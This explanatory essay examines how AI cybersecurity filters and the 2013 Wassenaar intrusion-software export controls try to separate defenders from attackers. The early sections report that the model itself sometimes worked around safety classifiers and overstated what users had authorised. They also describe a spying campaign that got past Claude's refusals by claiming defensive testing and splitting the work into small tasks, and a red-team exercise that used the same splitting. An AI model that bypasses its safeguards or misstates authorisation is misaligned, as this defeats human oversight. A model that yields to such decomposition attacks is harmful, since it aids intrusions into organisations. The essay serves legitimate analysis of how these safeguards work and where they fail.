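In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which a group used Claude Code to break into the systems of companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuaded the model that it was helping with defensive tests.

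The attackers also divided the work into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried it out without access to the wider plan. A filter that checked these requests one at a time would have had little basis for blocking them, regardless of how the attackers explained them.

A claim to have permission is evidence of honesty only if honest people make it more often than dishonest ones. Suppose that one user in 100 is an attacker, that every attacker claims to have permission, and that only half of the defenders mention it. About 2% of the users who make the claim are then attackers, twice the share among all users. A filter that had learned this pattern could reasonably treat the claim as a slight warning sign. This would fit one of the explanations that Campbell and colleagues suggest for their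 finding about permission, although the finding is shaky.

A stated bad purpose is much better evidence of intent than a stated good one, because people rarely gain anything by falsely claiming to mean harm. Anthropic forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" even from users it has verified. The rule is sensible, but it will mostly catch attackers who are careless or unusually open about their intent.

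Training models to be more trusting would help liars as well as honest defenders. Anthropic found that the model underlying Fable 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission it could not check. The company reports this as a weakness, along with a greater willingness to cooperate with misuse. A defender might welcome the same trait, but the separate classifier could still block the request.

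In rare cases, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model itself working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It was apparently trying to finish the user's task. So a statement of permission inside a long task may not reflect what a human said.

### Does it help to look at more than one request?

The spies' sustained activity exposed them. At its peak, they made thousands of requests, often several per second. A system that examines a whole session, or an account over several days, has much more evidence than one that sees a single request. It could detect, for example, that a user is scanning 30 unrelated organisations. Anthropic runs this kind of monitoring after the fact, alongside its classifiers.

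The drawback of monitoring is delay, since it caught the campaign only after the group had begun its attacks, and Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Volume is also an ambiguous sign, because Hugging Face's investigation also involved a sudden burst of thousands of requests full of attack commands. The better clue is probably whether the user is acting on other people's live systems or reading a record of what has already happened. But this will not settle every case, because responders have to work on live systems to remove an intruder.

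Attackers can also spread their requests across separate conversations. Anthropic hired a firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, and the firm spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic reports that the testers found 11 possible ways past the safeguards. In ten of these, they split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as requests for fixes, tests of those fixes and explanations of a type of flaw. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective, so the testers left it out.

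The approach was laborious and didn't achieve much. Six of the ten attempts produced no working exploit. The other four succeeded only with help from a second, weaker model, and Anthropic expects that such models could have done about as well unaided. Still, the policy allowed each separate request, so even a classifier that followed it perfectly would have let them all through. A stricter filter could have stopped them only by refusing to explain flaws or test patches, which defenders routinely ask for.

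### How much can a better filter fix?

Many of the blocks that annoyed users in the summer of 2026 were avoidable. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. Part of that drop came from allowing searches for flaws in source code, and part from a classifier that made fewer mistakes. Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust.

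If that is right, Anthropic did not have to accept more misuse to get the later improvement. A company can cut false positives by narrowing the safety margin, at the risk of letting more attackers through. It can also train a classifier that separates the categories more accurately, which helps defenders without helping attackers. An investigator reading a log and a criminal writing ransomware usually send different requests, and a good classifier should distinguish them.

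It is difficult to measure how often safeguards block defenders. To test Fable 5.1 on defensive work, Anthropic sampled real security-related sessions from older Claude models and used a language model to judge which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. But the judging model had only the session as evidence, so it could identify work that looked defensive but could not determine whether the user was a defender. The test therefore probably left out many of the hardest cases, in which a real defender's session looked like an attack.

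Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, and more training on the text of requests will not change that. An authorised tester and an attacker may ask for a working exploit for the same server in the same words.

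## What did the 2013 controls on intrusion software restrict, and why did defenders object?

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of tools for "intrusion software", their term for a class of programs that includes spyware. They were responding to European companies that had sold spyware to governments, which used it on their critics. Security researchers soon objected that the wording also covered things they send one another to fix flaws, a problem much like the one designers of AI filters face.

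### Spyware for governments

When revolutions overthrew several Arab governments in 2011, some of those governments' records revealed that Western companies had supplied censorship and surveillance technology to repressive states, according to Anderson's *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (2015). Anderson, a computer scientist, submitted them jointly with five rights groups, including Human Rights Watch.

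The French company Amesys had supplied Libya with Eagle, a system for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale. In Bahrain, users of the spyware FinFisher allegedly targeted about 77 computers, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). France later proposed a control on internet monitoring systems, and the UK proposed the one on intrusion software. The French control caused little trouble because it covered only systems that performed every function on a list, and BIS expected it to apply to five or six products.

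Officials gave two different reasons for the British control. In 2015 the UK government told exporters that it had "real concerns" about the use of the controlled tools to breach human rights, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. But in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a British official cited cyberattacks by criminals and states, and companies that built toolkits out of software flaws. A control meant to prevent repression could apply only to sales to governments, but if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks, there is a reason to cover every buyer.

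The case for some kind of control grew stronger in July 2015, when leaked documents from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, listed customers in about 45 countries, including Bahrain, Ethiopia and Sudan. In comments first sent to BIS that month, Privacy International (2018) added that the company had faced no export restrictions before the new controls.

### What counted as intrusion software?

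The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) marks the definition of intrusion software as new on December 4, 2013. The full wording is in its March 2015 control list, *WA-LIST (14) 2*. A program must meet two criteria to count as intrusion software, and it can meet each in either of two ways.

| Test | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the program is designed to get past | "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" | Spyware that hides from antivirus software |
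| | or "to defeat 'protective countermeasures'" | An exploit that still works when the system's built-in defences are on |
| What the program does | Extracts data, or modifies system or user data | Copying messages from a phone |
| | or modifies a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs outside instructions | Making a map server run a stranger's commands |

Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and systems that detect intrusions. Protective countermeasures are techniques that help programs run safely, and the list gives three examples. Data Execution Prevention stops a computer from running data as if it were code. Address Space Layout Randomisation (ASLR) puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Sandboxing confines a program to a small part of the system.

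Most software would meet the definition's requirement for what a program does, since a word processor modifies user data every time someone saves a letter. The main limit must therefore be the requirement that someone designed the program to hide from monitoring or defeat a protection.

The definition excludes debuggers, which programmers use to pause and inspect a running program, as well as reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine. It also excludes copy-protection software and software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their equipment. An anti-theft program may hide from whoever has the laptop and report its location, much as spyware would. Its exclusion depends on who is meant to install it and why, so even this technical definition relies partly on users and purposes.

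BIS later said that the definition also did not cover malware designed to destroy data, although deleting a file is arguably a way of modifying user data.

### Controlling the tools but not the spyware

The drafters defined intrusion software but controlled related items rather than the software itself. British officials told Privacy International that controlling the software directly would have stopped researchers from sharing malware samples, and that anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone might have been breaking export law.

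| Entry | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | A ready-made server for infecting suspects' phones |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes | The program an operator uses to send commands to infected phones |
| 4.E.1.c | "Technology" for the development of intrusion software | A design plan for an exploit, or training in how to write one |

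Two other entries extended the control to software for making these products and to technology for making or using them, as is usual on Wassenaar lists.

The arrangement makes sense for a product like FinFisher, whose makers supplied ways to get the spyware onto a target's device, including USB sticks, fake websites and fake software updates. A government that buys such a system needs the delivery and control software, but a researcher studying one captured sample usually doesn't.

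The list's general notes also exempted basic scientific research and software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that people could share it without restriction. They also exempted software that was sold from stock to anyone and designed for users to install without much help. British officials believed these exemptions would protect penetration testers, because nearly all their software was either open source or on unrestricted sale. But the British presentation in 2017 gave penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item and listed only open-source versions as exempt. The example may have referred only to products that vendors sell to selected customers, but a tester would not have known that from the slide.

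The technology entry, 4.E.1.c, covers the knowledge needed to write intrusion software, even though the software itself is not controlled. The other two main entries cover products that handle intrusion software. On Wassenaar lists, "development" includes every stage before mass production, such as design research and prototype testing. A researcher could therefore send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how to build it. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1 take almost the opposite approach, blocking exploit development but allowing many explanations of how flaws work.

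### The US proposal of May 2015

European Union members applied the new controls from the start of 2015. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took longer because it was unsure which products the controls would cover. Its proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, appeared in the Federal Register on May 20, 2015. BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked companies whether it would harm their legitimate research or their ability to protect networks.

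The proposal used the Wassenaar definition unchanged. Exporters would need a licence for every destination but Canada, and almost the only exception was for some exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS also withdrew the usual exception for mass-market software. According to Privacy International, BIS did this because most of the products it had identified contained encryption and were already ineligible for that exception.

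BIS would look favourably on applications to export to most foreign branches of American companies, to commercial partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It would judge other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

However, BIS would presume that it should refuse applications for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". The proposal defined neither term, but a rootkit is usually software that hides an intruder's presence deep inside a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

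Two sentences in the explanatory notes caused particular alarm. One said the controls included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses. The other said controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices", which many researchers took to describe their own work.

BIS responded in June with answers to frequently asked questions, which Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, quotes at length in his comments on the rule. BIS said that exploits, proofs of concept and malware samples would not need licences. People could also freely share information about how to find a flaw, what caused it and how to test it. A licence would be needed for information on making an exploit that could "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures", or on preparing an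 exploit for delivery.

### One email to a foreign vendor

Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's software for running power stations. The researcher writes a proof of concept that bypasses ASLR and makes the software open the Windows calculator, a traditional and harmless way to show that an exploit works. The researcher emails the company the proof of concept, notes on the flaw, an explanation of how the exploit bypasses ASLR, and a small program that generates versions of the exploit for other releases of the software.

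| Item in the email | Clause it may meet | Licence under the US proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on the flaw and its cause | None, on BIS's reading | No |
| Proof of concept | The definition of intrusion software, because it defeats ASLR and makes the program run outside instructions | No, because no entry controls intrusion software itself |
| Explanation of how it beats ASLR | 4.E.1.c, technology for developing intrusion software | Probably, unless the researcher intends it for publication |
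| Program that generates new versions | 4.D.4, software for generating intrusion software | Probably, unless it is publicly available |

In answer to a very similar question, BIS said that a researcher could privately send an exploit to a foreign vendor without a licence, but that the technology entry might cover information "that may accompany the disclosure" if it was for developing intrusion software.

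Publication would remove the need for a licence, since BIS did not control information sent to a vendor on the understanding that it would become public. But publishing a working attack on power stations could be dangerous, and some operators might be unable to install a patch for a long time. A licence would therefore most likely be required for the flaws that are most dangerous to publish.

The researcher might also have trouble getting a licence. The favourable treatment for commercial partners applied to foreign businesses with a contractual tie to an American company, and a stranger who reports a flaw usually has no such contract. The presumption of refusal might also apply, because the German company did not know about the flaw. BIS said on a web page that it had in mind delivery tools that contain or support zero-day exploits, but the text of the proposed policy covered every controlled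 cybersecurity item, including technology.

The German company could try to work out the explanation from the proof of concept. Bratus objects that this wastes the time of people who need to fix the flaw, and that a vendor who doesn't fully understand an exploit may release a patch that stops only that one example. The restriction also seems to have little benefit in this case, because the company would already have a working exploit, the item that could do immediate damage.

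### Did the definition describe ordinary software?

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues raised this objection seven months before the US proposal, in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* (2014). They argued that programmers routinely change how other programs run. For instance, Microsoft's Detours library intercepts a program's calls to Windows so that developers can monitor, debug or patch the program. Malware authors use Detours too. BlackICE, an early firewall, installed itself by altering Windows in a similar way.

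Detours is one of the weaker examples. It changes a program's execution path, but it's not obvious that Microsoft designed it to avoid detection or defeat a protection, and the definition requires one or the other. Web browser add-ons, which Bratus and colleagues also mention, are weak examples for the same reason. Software that patches a running program is a better example. It may have to search memory for parts of the program that ASLR has moved, which could reasonably count as defeating ASLR.

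The malware sandbox, described in Bratus's 2015 comments, is probably the strongest example. It is a sealed environment in which analysts run hostile software to see what it does, and many antivirus products contain one. A sandbox is specially designed to operate intrusion software and sometimes to communicate with it, so on a plain reading it meets 4.D.4. BIS had said that penetration-testing tools were the only defensive products it knew the rule would catch.

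Responders sometimes have to defeat malware's protections, because ransomware may use them to stop anyone from recovering the victim's files. Bratus gives the example of a tool that Cisco released for victims of the TeslaCrypt ransomware, which got past the malware's defences and extracted the key to the files. By his reading, the tool was itself intrusion software. Sending it abroad would have been legal, but software specially designed to deliver it would have been controlled unless that delivery software was publicly available.

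The list of exclusions did not solve this, because it named whole products, while security researchers often work on components. A debugger was exempt, for example, but Bratus and colleagues doubted that its component for taking control of another program would be exempt if exported separately.

In December 2015, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) made a more basic criticism. The definition was supposed to describe what software does, regardless of what anyone intended. But Bratus pointed out that an inspector cannot find a program's "standard execution path" by reading its code, because what counts as standard depends on what the developers meant the program to do. Developers sometimes decide only in hindsight that a feature was a mistake, in some cases more than 20 years after writing it. An inspector would therefore lack a fact that the definition depends on, much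 as an AI filter cannot tell from a request whether the sender is authorised.

This criticism is persuasive up to a point, but many legal definitions work for typical cases even though their boundaries are unclear. Nobody seriously doubted that FinFisher's control software was meant to operate intrusion software. Access Now, one of the groups that signed the joint comments with Anderson, reviewed documents about existing products and found both of the 2013 surveillance controls narrowly tailored. The problem was that the borderline cases included security research.

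Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send out data it did not create, unless the data's creator, or a user or administrator of the system, had given informed permission. The proposal comes closer to identifying what is wrong with spyware, and it would not restrict most patches and firewalls. But a penetration-testing tool and a spying tool may copy the same files, and whether the administrator gave permission may depend on what the buyer does long after the export. A licensing officer would have to rely on the seller's description of the intended customers.

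### How long would a licence take?

Defenders also objected that licensing was too slow, a problem that even a precise definition would not have solved. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the company would need thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of licences. Its engineers work in many countries and discuss flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems and in person. Because the US proposal applied the deemed export rule, a conversation inside an American office could also require a licence.

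BIS estimated that an application took 58 minutes to complete. At that rate, 10,000 applications would take about 9,700 hours, or nearly five people's full-time work for a year. BIS expected to reduce the burden by issuing broad licences for certain types of users and destinations, and one of these might have replaced many of Google's applications. But BIS did not specify in the proposed rule who would qualify, so companies had to comment without knowing whether the broad licences would cover them.

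The wait for a decision would probably have mattered more than the paperwork. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, told Bratus that licensing could delay a tool by a few days to several weeks. He described a foreign branch of an American company that wants to test its 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. The head office has bought Canvas, a commercial penetration-testing product, but can't send it to the branch without a licence, and attackers can exploit the flaw while the branch waits. The intruders in the GeoServer case needed only eleven days after the flaw they exploited became public, so a licence that took several weeks would have come too late.

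Arce's other example was forensic work. Investigators may use exploits to get into a suspect's phone and copy its data. If the phone is a new model, they need a new version of their software, and they could lose the chance to collect the evidence while the software's supplier waits for a licence.

Defense Daily reported that Cisco's Eric Wenger also objected that a company couldn't expect to find everyone it needed to secure a complex network in one country. Google wanted standing exceptions for anyone reporting a flaw to a manufacturer to get it fixed, and for sharing information among a company's own engineers anywhere in the world. It held that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug, so fast approval alone would not have satisfied it.

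### Would uncertainty stop people from doing legal work?

People who aren't sure what a rule means can be deterred from doing things it permits. This objection would hold even if BIS's narrow reading were right, because a researcher has to decide whether to send an email before any court or official has settled what the rule means.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a civil liberties group, pointed to statements by Randy Wheeler, who ran the BIS division responsible for the rule. Wheeler said that vulnerability research was not controlled, but also that the rule would cover software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale. EFF replied that researchers use the same software to write proofs of concept showing that their findings are valid, and that the only difference between these and the exploits for sale is "the existence of a price tag".

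Researchers can't easily do without proofs of concept. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," Bratus told Engadget (*Weaponizing code*, 2015), comparing them to a physicist's experiments. BIS tried to help by saying that malware which "only leaves evidence of a successful security breach" would fall outside the definition. Bratus called this self-contradictory, because an exploit usually has to make the program run outside instructions to leave such evidence, which is part of the definition. British guidance was more practical and exempted exploits that only open the calculator.

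The undefined terms made matters worse. Whether an exploit is a zero-day depends on who already knows about the flaw, and Bratus noted that antivirus products themselves use rootkit techniques to monitor other programs. Four members of Congress from both parties, Jim Langevin, Michael McCaul, David Schweikert and Ted Lieu, made a similar point in their own comment, writing that a company may want to test its defences against an unfamiliar threat by using a zero-day attack. They warned of "a chilling effect on research" that could slow the disclosure of flaws.

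Even large companies with lawyers wanted clearer rules. Google said it had a team of lawyers, and it still asked BIS for a simple flowchart. An independent researcher who reports flaws for free has much less reason to work through the licensing rules. RCE Security, a security researcher's website, warned that people might not even start disclosing a flaw if they had to apply for a licence and possibly give their government all the details. The worry about handing over details had some basis for controlled tools, because the proposal let BIS ask for the relevant source code.

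These predictions were about a rule that never took effect, and they came mostly from people who would have had to comply with it. Those people knew more than anyone else about how researchers exchange information, so they may have been right, but their predictions can't show how many people would have stopped reporting flaws.

### Privacy International's reply

Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on surveillance exports, thought that much of the criticism misread them. It pointed out that the entries covered systems for creating, delivering and directing spyware, and that neither the British government nor BIS intended to control exploits. British officials said that nobody needed a licence to report a flaw, whether or not it was already known. They also said that the controls did not cover software for removing a phone maker's restrictions, or fuzzers, which look for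 flaws by feeding a program unexpected input. Privacy International had explained earlier, in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, that the drafters never meant to catch legitimate research tools, although it found the technology entry worrying.

The reply was right about exploits, and some critics had missed the distinction. EFF, for example, wrote that on "a plain reading" the US proposal seemed to control intrusion software itself. But the proposed entries, like Wassenaar's, covered only related systems, software and technology.

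Privacy International had a weaker case on research, and its July comments to BIS were more cautious than its earlier post. The group accepted that an American who designed an exploit and sent the design to a foreign company would need a licence if the exploit met the definition and no exemption applied. It also accepted that the exemption for published material was inadequate, since much security research never becomes public and some of it shouldn't. It asked BIS for explicit protections and a second draft.

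By July, both sides agreed that people could send exploits under the controls but might not be free to explain them. They still disagreed about whether the controls were worth repairing. Privacy International wanted to keep them because of what companies like Hacking Team were selling, while Bratus and colleagues wanted to replace the definition entirely.

### Which problems came from Wassenaar, and which from Washington?

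Critics often attacked the Wassenaar list and the US proposal together, but BIS could fix only some of the problems by itself.

| Problem | Wassenaar list | US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The definition may cover ordinary techniques | Yes | Same definition |
| Explaining an exploit may need a licence | Yes, through 4.E.1.c | Yes |
| Malware sandboxes may be controlled | Yes, unless public or mass-market | Yes, unless public |
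| Mass-market testing tools need a licence | No | Yes |
| BIS presumes refusal for zero-day and rootkit capabilities | No | Yes |
| Sharing with a foreign colleague in the same office counts as an export | Left to each state | Yes |

The definition and the technology entry came from Wassenaar. BIS made the problem worse by writing about "proprietary research", though only in its explanatory notes. Its proposed entry covered technology "required" for developing intrusion software, which BIS took to mean only the part peculiarly responsible for meeting the definition. On its face, this was slightly narrower than the Wassenaar entry, which did not include the word "required".

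The complaints about delay were mainly about the US version of the controls. Wassenaar let each state decide how to issue licences, and the US proposal required them for nearly every destination, with no exception for transfers within a company. EFF overstated the difference when it said the proposal left out Wassenaar's exceptions. BIS had deliberately left out the one for mass-market software, but published information remained exempt under general US rules.

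The 2013 controls left researchers in every member state unsure how to interpret "standard execution path". Researchers subject to American rules also had to worry about zero-day and rootkit capabilities, which those rules did not define.

BIS could therefore have solved much of the problem by restoring the mass-market exception, dropping the presumption of refusal and granting exceptions for reporting flaws. Anderson and the five rights groups suggested several changes of this kind. They also wanted to limit the technology control to transfers to governments, or for military or police use. The control would then have depended on the user and intended use as well as on capability, and the researcher writing to the German company would no longer have needed a licence. Google agreed that exceptions would help but argued that members could fix the scope of the controls only at Wassenaar.

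### The United States asks to renegotiate

BIS received more than 260 comments, and Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in January 2016 that nearly all were negative. Some opponents thought no version of the Wassenaar control could work without seriously harming security, while others supported its aims and suggested changes. More than a hundred members of Congress had also written to Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, asking her to intervene.

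The administration gave way on March 1, 2016. In a letter to companies and trade associations that had commented, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States had asked the other Wassenaar members to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software (Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). That control could have required a researcher to get a licence before explaining an exploit to a foreign vendor. All 41 members would have to approve the change, and Pritzker said she could not predict whether they would.

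## Which exemptions did the dispute produce, and what do they leave out?

The United States did not get the deletion Pritzker had asked for, so the control on technology for developing intrusion software is still on the Wassenaar list. Since December 2017, however, it has not applied to information that people exchange to fix a flaw or respond to a breach. Members also narrowed the entries for equipment and software, and in 2021 the United States added a licence exception that goes further. Defenders can now send most of what they need to most of the people they need to reach. The main gaps concern government recipients, programs that control attacks, and security testing that isn't tied to a particular flaw or breach.

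### What changed in 2016, and what in 2017?

BIS later listed three results of the renegotiation and dated their publication to December 2017. The exemptions did come in 2017, but members had agreed on one of the three results a year earlier. At the 2016 plenary, where members approve changes to the lists, they reworded the opening lines of the equipment and software entries, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's summary for that year. The 2017 summary records no further change to those lines, so the new phrase "command and control" must date from 2016.

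| Plenary | Entry | Change | Drafting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Equipment (4.A.5) and software (4.D.4) | "Command and control" replaces "operation" and "communication with" | Describe the item more narrowly |
| 2017 | Software (4.D.4) | New note on software updates | Exclude a type of product, if the system's owner agrees to it and the result is harmless |
| 2017 | Technology (4.E.1) | New notes on vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response | Exclude an activity, depending on the recipient and the purpose |

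Bratus had objected that the 2013 wording covered malware sandboxes. The new wording fits a server that sends infected computers commands specifying what to steal. It fits a sandbox less well, because a sandbox mostly runs the malware and records what happens. But a sandbox that imitates the attacker's server may have to send commands too.

The change did little for penetration-testing products, many of which launch exploits and then direct them. It may not have changed much in practice either. One answer in BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), the official guidance on the American version of the controls, still uses the 2013 wording to describe the entries.

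The note on updates deals with a different problem, which is that an updater alters programs on other people's computers and may have to get past protections to do so. The note excludes software designed only to deliver updates, provided that the update runs only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator and that the updated program is not intrusion software or a tool for controlling it.

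An ordinary phone updater meets both conditions. But suppose investigators take over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and write a program that orders every infected machine to delete the malware. The note does not apply, because the machines' owners never agreed to the change.

### Who may receive an explanation of an exploit?

BIS copied Wassenaar's definitions of the two exempt activities into its interim rule, published in the Federal Register as *Information Security Controls* (2021). Each definition describes a three-part process.

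| | Vulnerability disclosure | Cyber incident response |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender does | "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with" | "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident with" |
| Who is at the other end | "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation" | The same |
| Purpose | "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability" | "to address the cybersecurity incident" |

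Neither definition depends on how dangerous the information is. An explanation of how an exploit works is exempt if it goes to the company that will write the patch, but not if it goes to a company that wants to break into phones. Wassenaar members kept a list based on capability and added exemptions based on user and intended use.

This solves much of the problem for the American researcher who writes to a German company about its power-station software. BIS confirms that a researcher may explain an exploit privately to a foreign vendor, even with no plan to publish it, as long as the purpose is to fix the flaw.

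BIS's examples of people responsible for remediation include network administrators, incident response teams, product developers and the organisers of bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bounty hunters are not among the examples. The list isn't exhaustive, but the definition is about information going to whoever will fix the flaw, so a company that replies to a foreign bounty hunter with advice on building a better exploit might fall outside the definition.

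A responder who wants a second opinion from a trusted colleague abroad has a similar difficulty. The colleague may receive the malware, because no entry controls it. But a description of how to build it is exempt only if the colleague has some responsibility for the repair, which could be hard to show for a friend who just has the right expertise.

A second note preserves governments' right to check that people who rely on the exemption qualify for it. BIS said it could ask for information for that purpose but did not intend to require extra compliance work in advance.

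The biggest limitation of the 2017 exemption is that Wassenaar attached it only to the technology entry, so it covers an analysis of command-and-control software but not the software itself. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, Katie Moussouris, a security entrepreneur who took part in the talks as a technical expert, said licensing could have held up the response to an attack like the WannaCry worm for days or weeks if defenders had to send such software, or an analysis of it, across a border.

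Moussouris was right to add that defenders should check their own country's rules before assuming that everything they do is exempt. Still, the exemption was a gain. CyberScoop quoted Jim Langevin, a congressman who had criticised the 2015 proposal, as calling such exemptions essential for defenders to share information quickly without fear of breaking licensing rules.

### What does License Exception ACE permit?

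The United States took almost four more years to put the controls into its own law. In October 2021, BIS published its interim rule, which took effect in March 2022. The rule created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which covers equipment and software as well as technology. An exporter who meets the conditions doesn't have to apply or send BIS any paperwork.

The 2015 proposal required a licence for nearly every destination. The current rule, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, instead permits exports unless one of several restrictions applies. Most of these restrictions depend on BIS's country groups. Group E contains countries under embargo or heavy sanctions, such as Iran. Group D contains countries that raise US concerns about national security (D:1) or weapons of mass destruction and missiles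 (D:2 to D:4), and countries under an arms embargo (D:5).

| Recipient of an intrusion tool | ACE available for ordinary business? | ACE available for disclosure or incident response? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in a Group E country | No | No |
| Government of a Group D country | No | No, with narrow exceptions |
| Private user in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China | Only for favoured users | Yes |
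| Private user in any other country | Yes | Yes |
| Government outside Groups D and E | Yes | Yes |

The favoured users are subsidiaries of US companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civil medical institutions. Under ACE, the American head office in Arce's example could send its testing tool to its foreign branch the same day, even if the branch were in China.

The narrow exceptions for Group D governments apply to a few friendly ones, which in 2021 included Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident response teams may receive controlled tools to respond to an incident, disclose a flaw or support an investigation. Their police and courts may receive only "digital artifacts" (traces found on a computer system), and only to investigate or prosecute an incident at a favoured user.

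Israel shows how much the type of recipient matters. It was in groups D:2 to D:4 but not D:1 or D:5, so a private Israeli company could receive a penetration-testing tool for any authorised purpose, while an Israeli ministry usually could not.

"Government" here includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, as well as utilities, airports and railways in which a government holds at least 25% of the votes or can appoint most of the board. BIS clarified this in the final rule of May 2022, after commenters complained that the definition was vague, and specified that favoured users do not count as government. A state-owned hospital in a Group D country can therefore receive a tool that a state-owned power company in the same country cannot, even if the same intruders have broken into both.

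None of these ACE permissions applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". Bratus and colleagues had wanted to include authorization in the definition of the controlled software, but BIS added it to the licence exception instead and left the definition unchanged.

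It seems better to base the test on what the seller knows about the customer than on the program's code. The code doesn't show whether future targets will agree to be attacked, but a seller can ask the customer and examine the contract. A customer who lies convincingly may still get through. Commenters asked when a seller would have "reason to know" about misuse. BIS answered in the Federal Register (2022) that its general guidance on knowing one's customers was sufficient, and declined to write guidance specific to this field.

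In May 2022 BIS closed one loophole by adding the new restriction to the licence exception in its older encryption rules. Those rules still cover products that contain certain kinds of encryption, so a seller could otherwise have escaped the restriction by adding encryption to an attack tool.

### Sending the evidence of a breach abroad

Suppose intruders break into an American manufacturer. Its staff recover the server logs, a malware sample, a working exploit, and the unpublished program the intruders used to control infected machines. An analyst also explains in writing how the exploit defeats the server's protections. The manufacturer wants to send all of this to an incident response firm abroad.

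| Item | How BIS would treat it | Licence for a private response firm? | Licence for a Chinese government team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Ordinary information | No | No |
| Malware sample | Intrusion software, which no entry controls | No | No |
| Working exploit | Intrusion software, which no entry controls | No | No |
| Explanation of the exploit | Technology, exempt as incident response | No | No |
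| Attack-control program | Software under 4.D.4 | No, because ACE applies | Yes |

The answers are the same for a private firm in Germany or China, but for different reasons. The German firm could receive the control program for any authorised purpose, while the Chinese firm could receive it only because it is responding to the breach. The manufacturer would also have to find out whether the Chinese firm was working for the Chinese government. In answer to a similar question, BIS said that consultants who advise a D:1 government count as government users. Embargoes and the Entity List can still block an export that these rules allow.

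Of the five items, the Wassenaar exemption affects only the explanation. On BIS's reading, the logs, the malware and the exploit needed no exemption. The control program needed one, but Wassenaar didn't provide it. Without ACE, the manufacturer could have told the response firm everything about how the program worked but would have needed a licence to send a copy.

Small changes in the facts would alter the result for that program. If the intruders had used a published tool, as the GeoServer intruders did with Stowaway, the rules would not apply to it. If the program encrypted its traffic, the encryption rules might govern it instead of ACE, with their own conditions. If it both directed other malware and counted as intrusion software, for instance because its makers had designed it to hide from antivirus products, BIS would treat it as intrusion software and not control it. BIS apparently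 had in mind malware that attackers plant on a victim's machine, but read literally, its answer means that making a control program stealthier can make it easier to export.

The guidance could make a careful reader too cautious about government recipients. One answer says without qualification that exports to Group D governments need a licence even for incident response. That is true of the control program, but under the interim rule in the Federal Register, the exemption for technology applies to any recipient. The manufacturer could therefore send a Chinese government team the explanation, but not the program it needs to test it.

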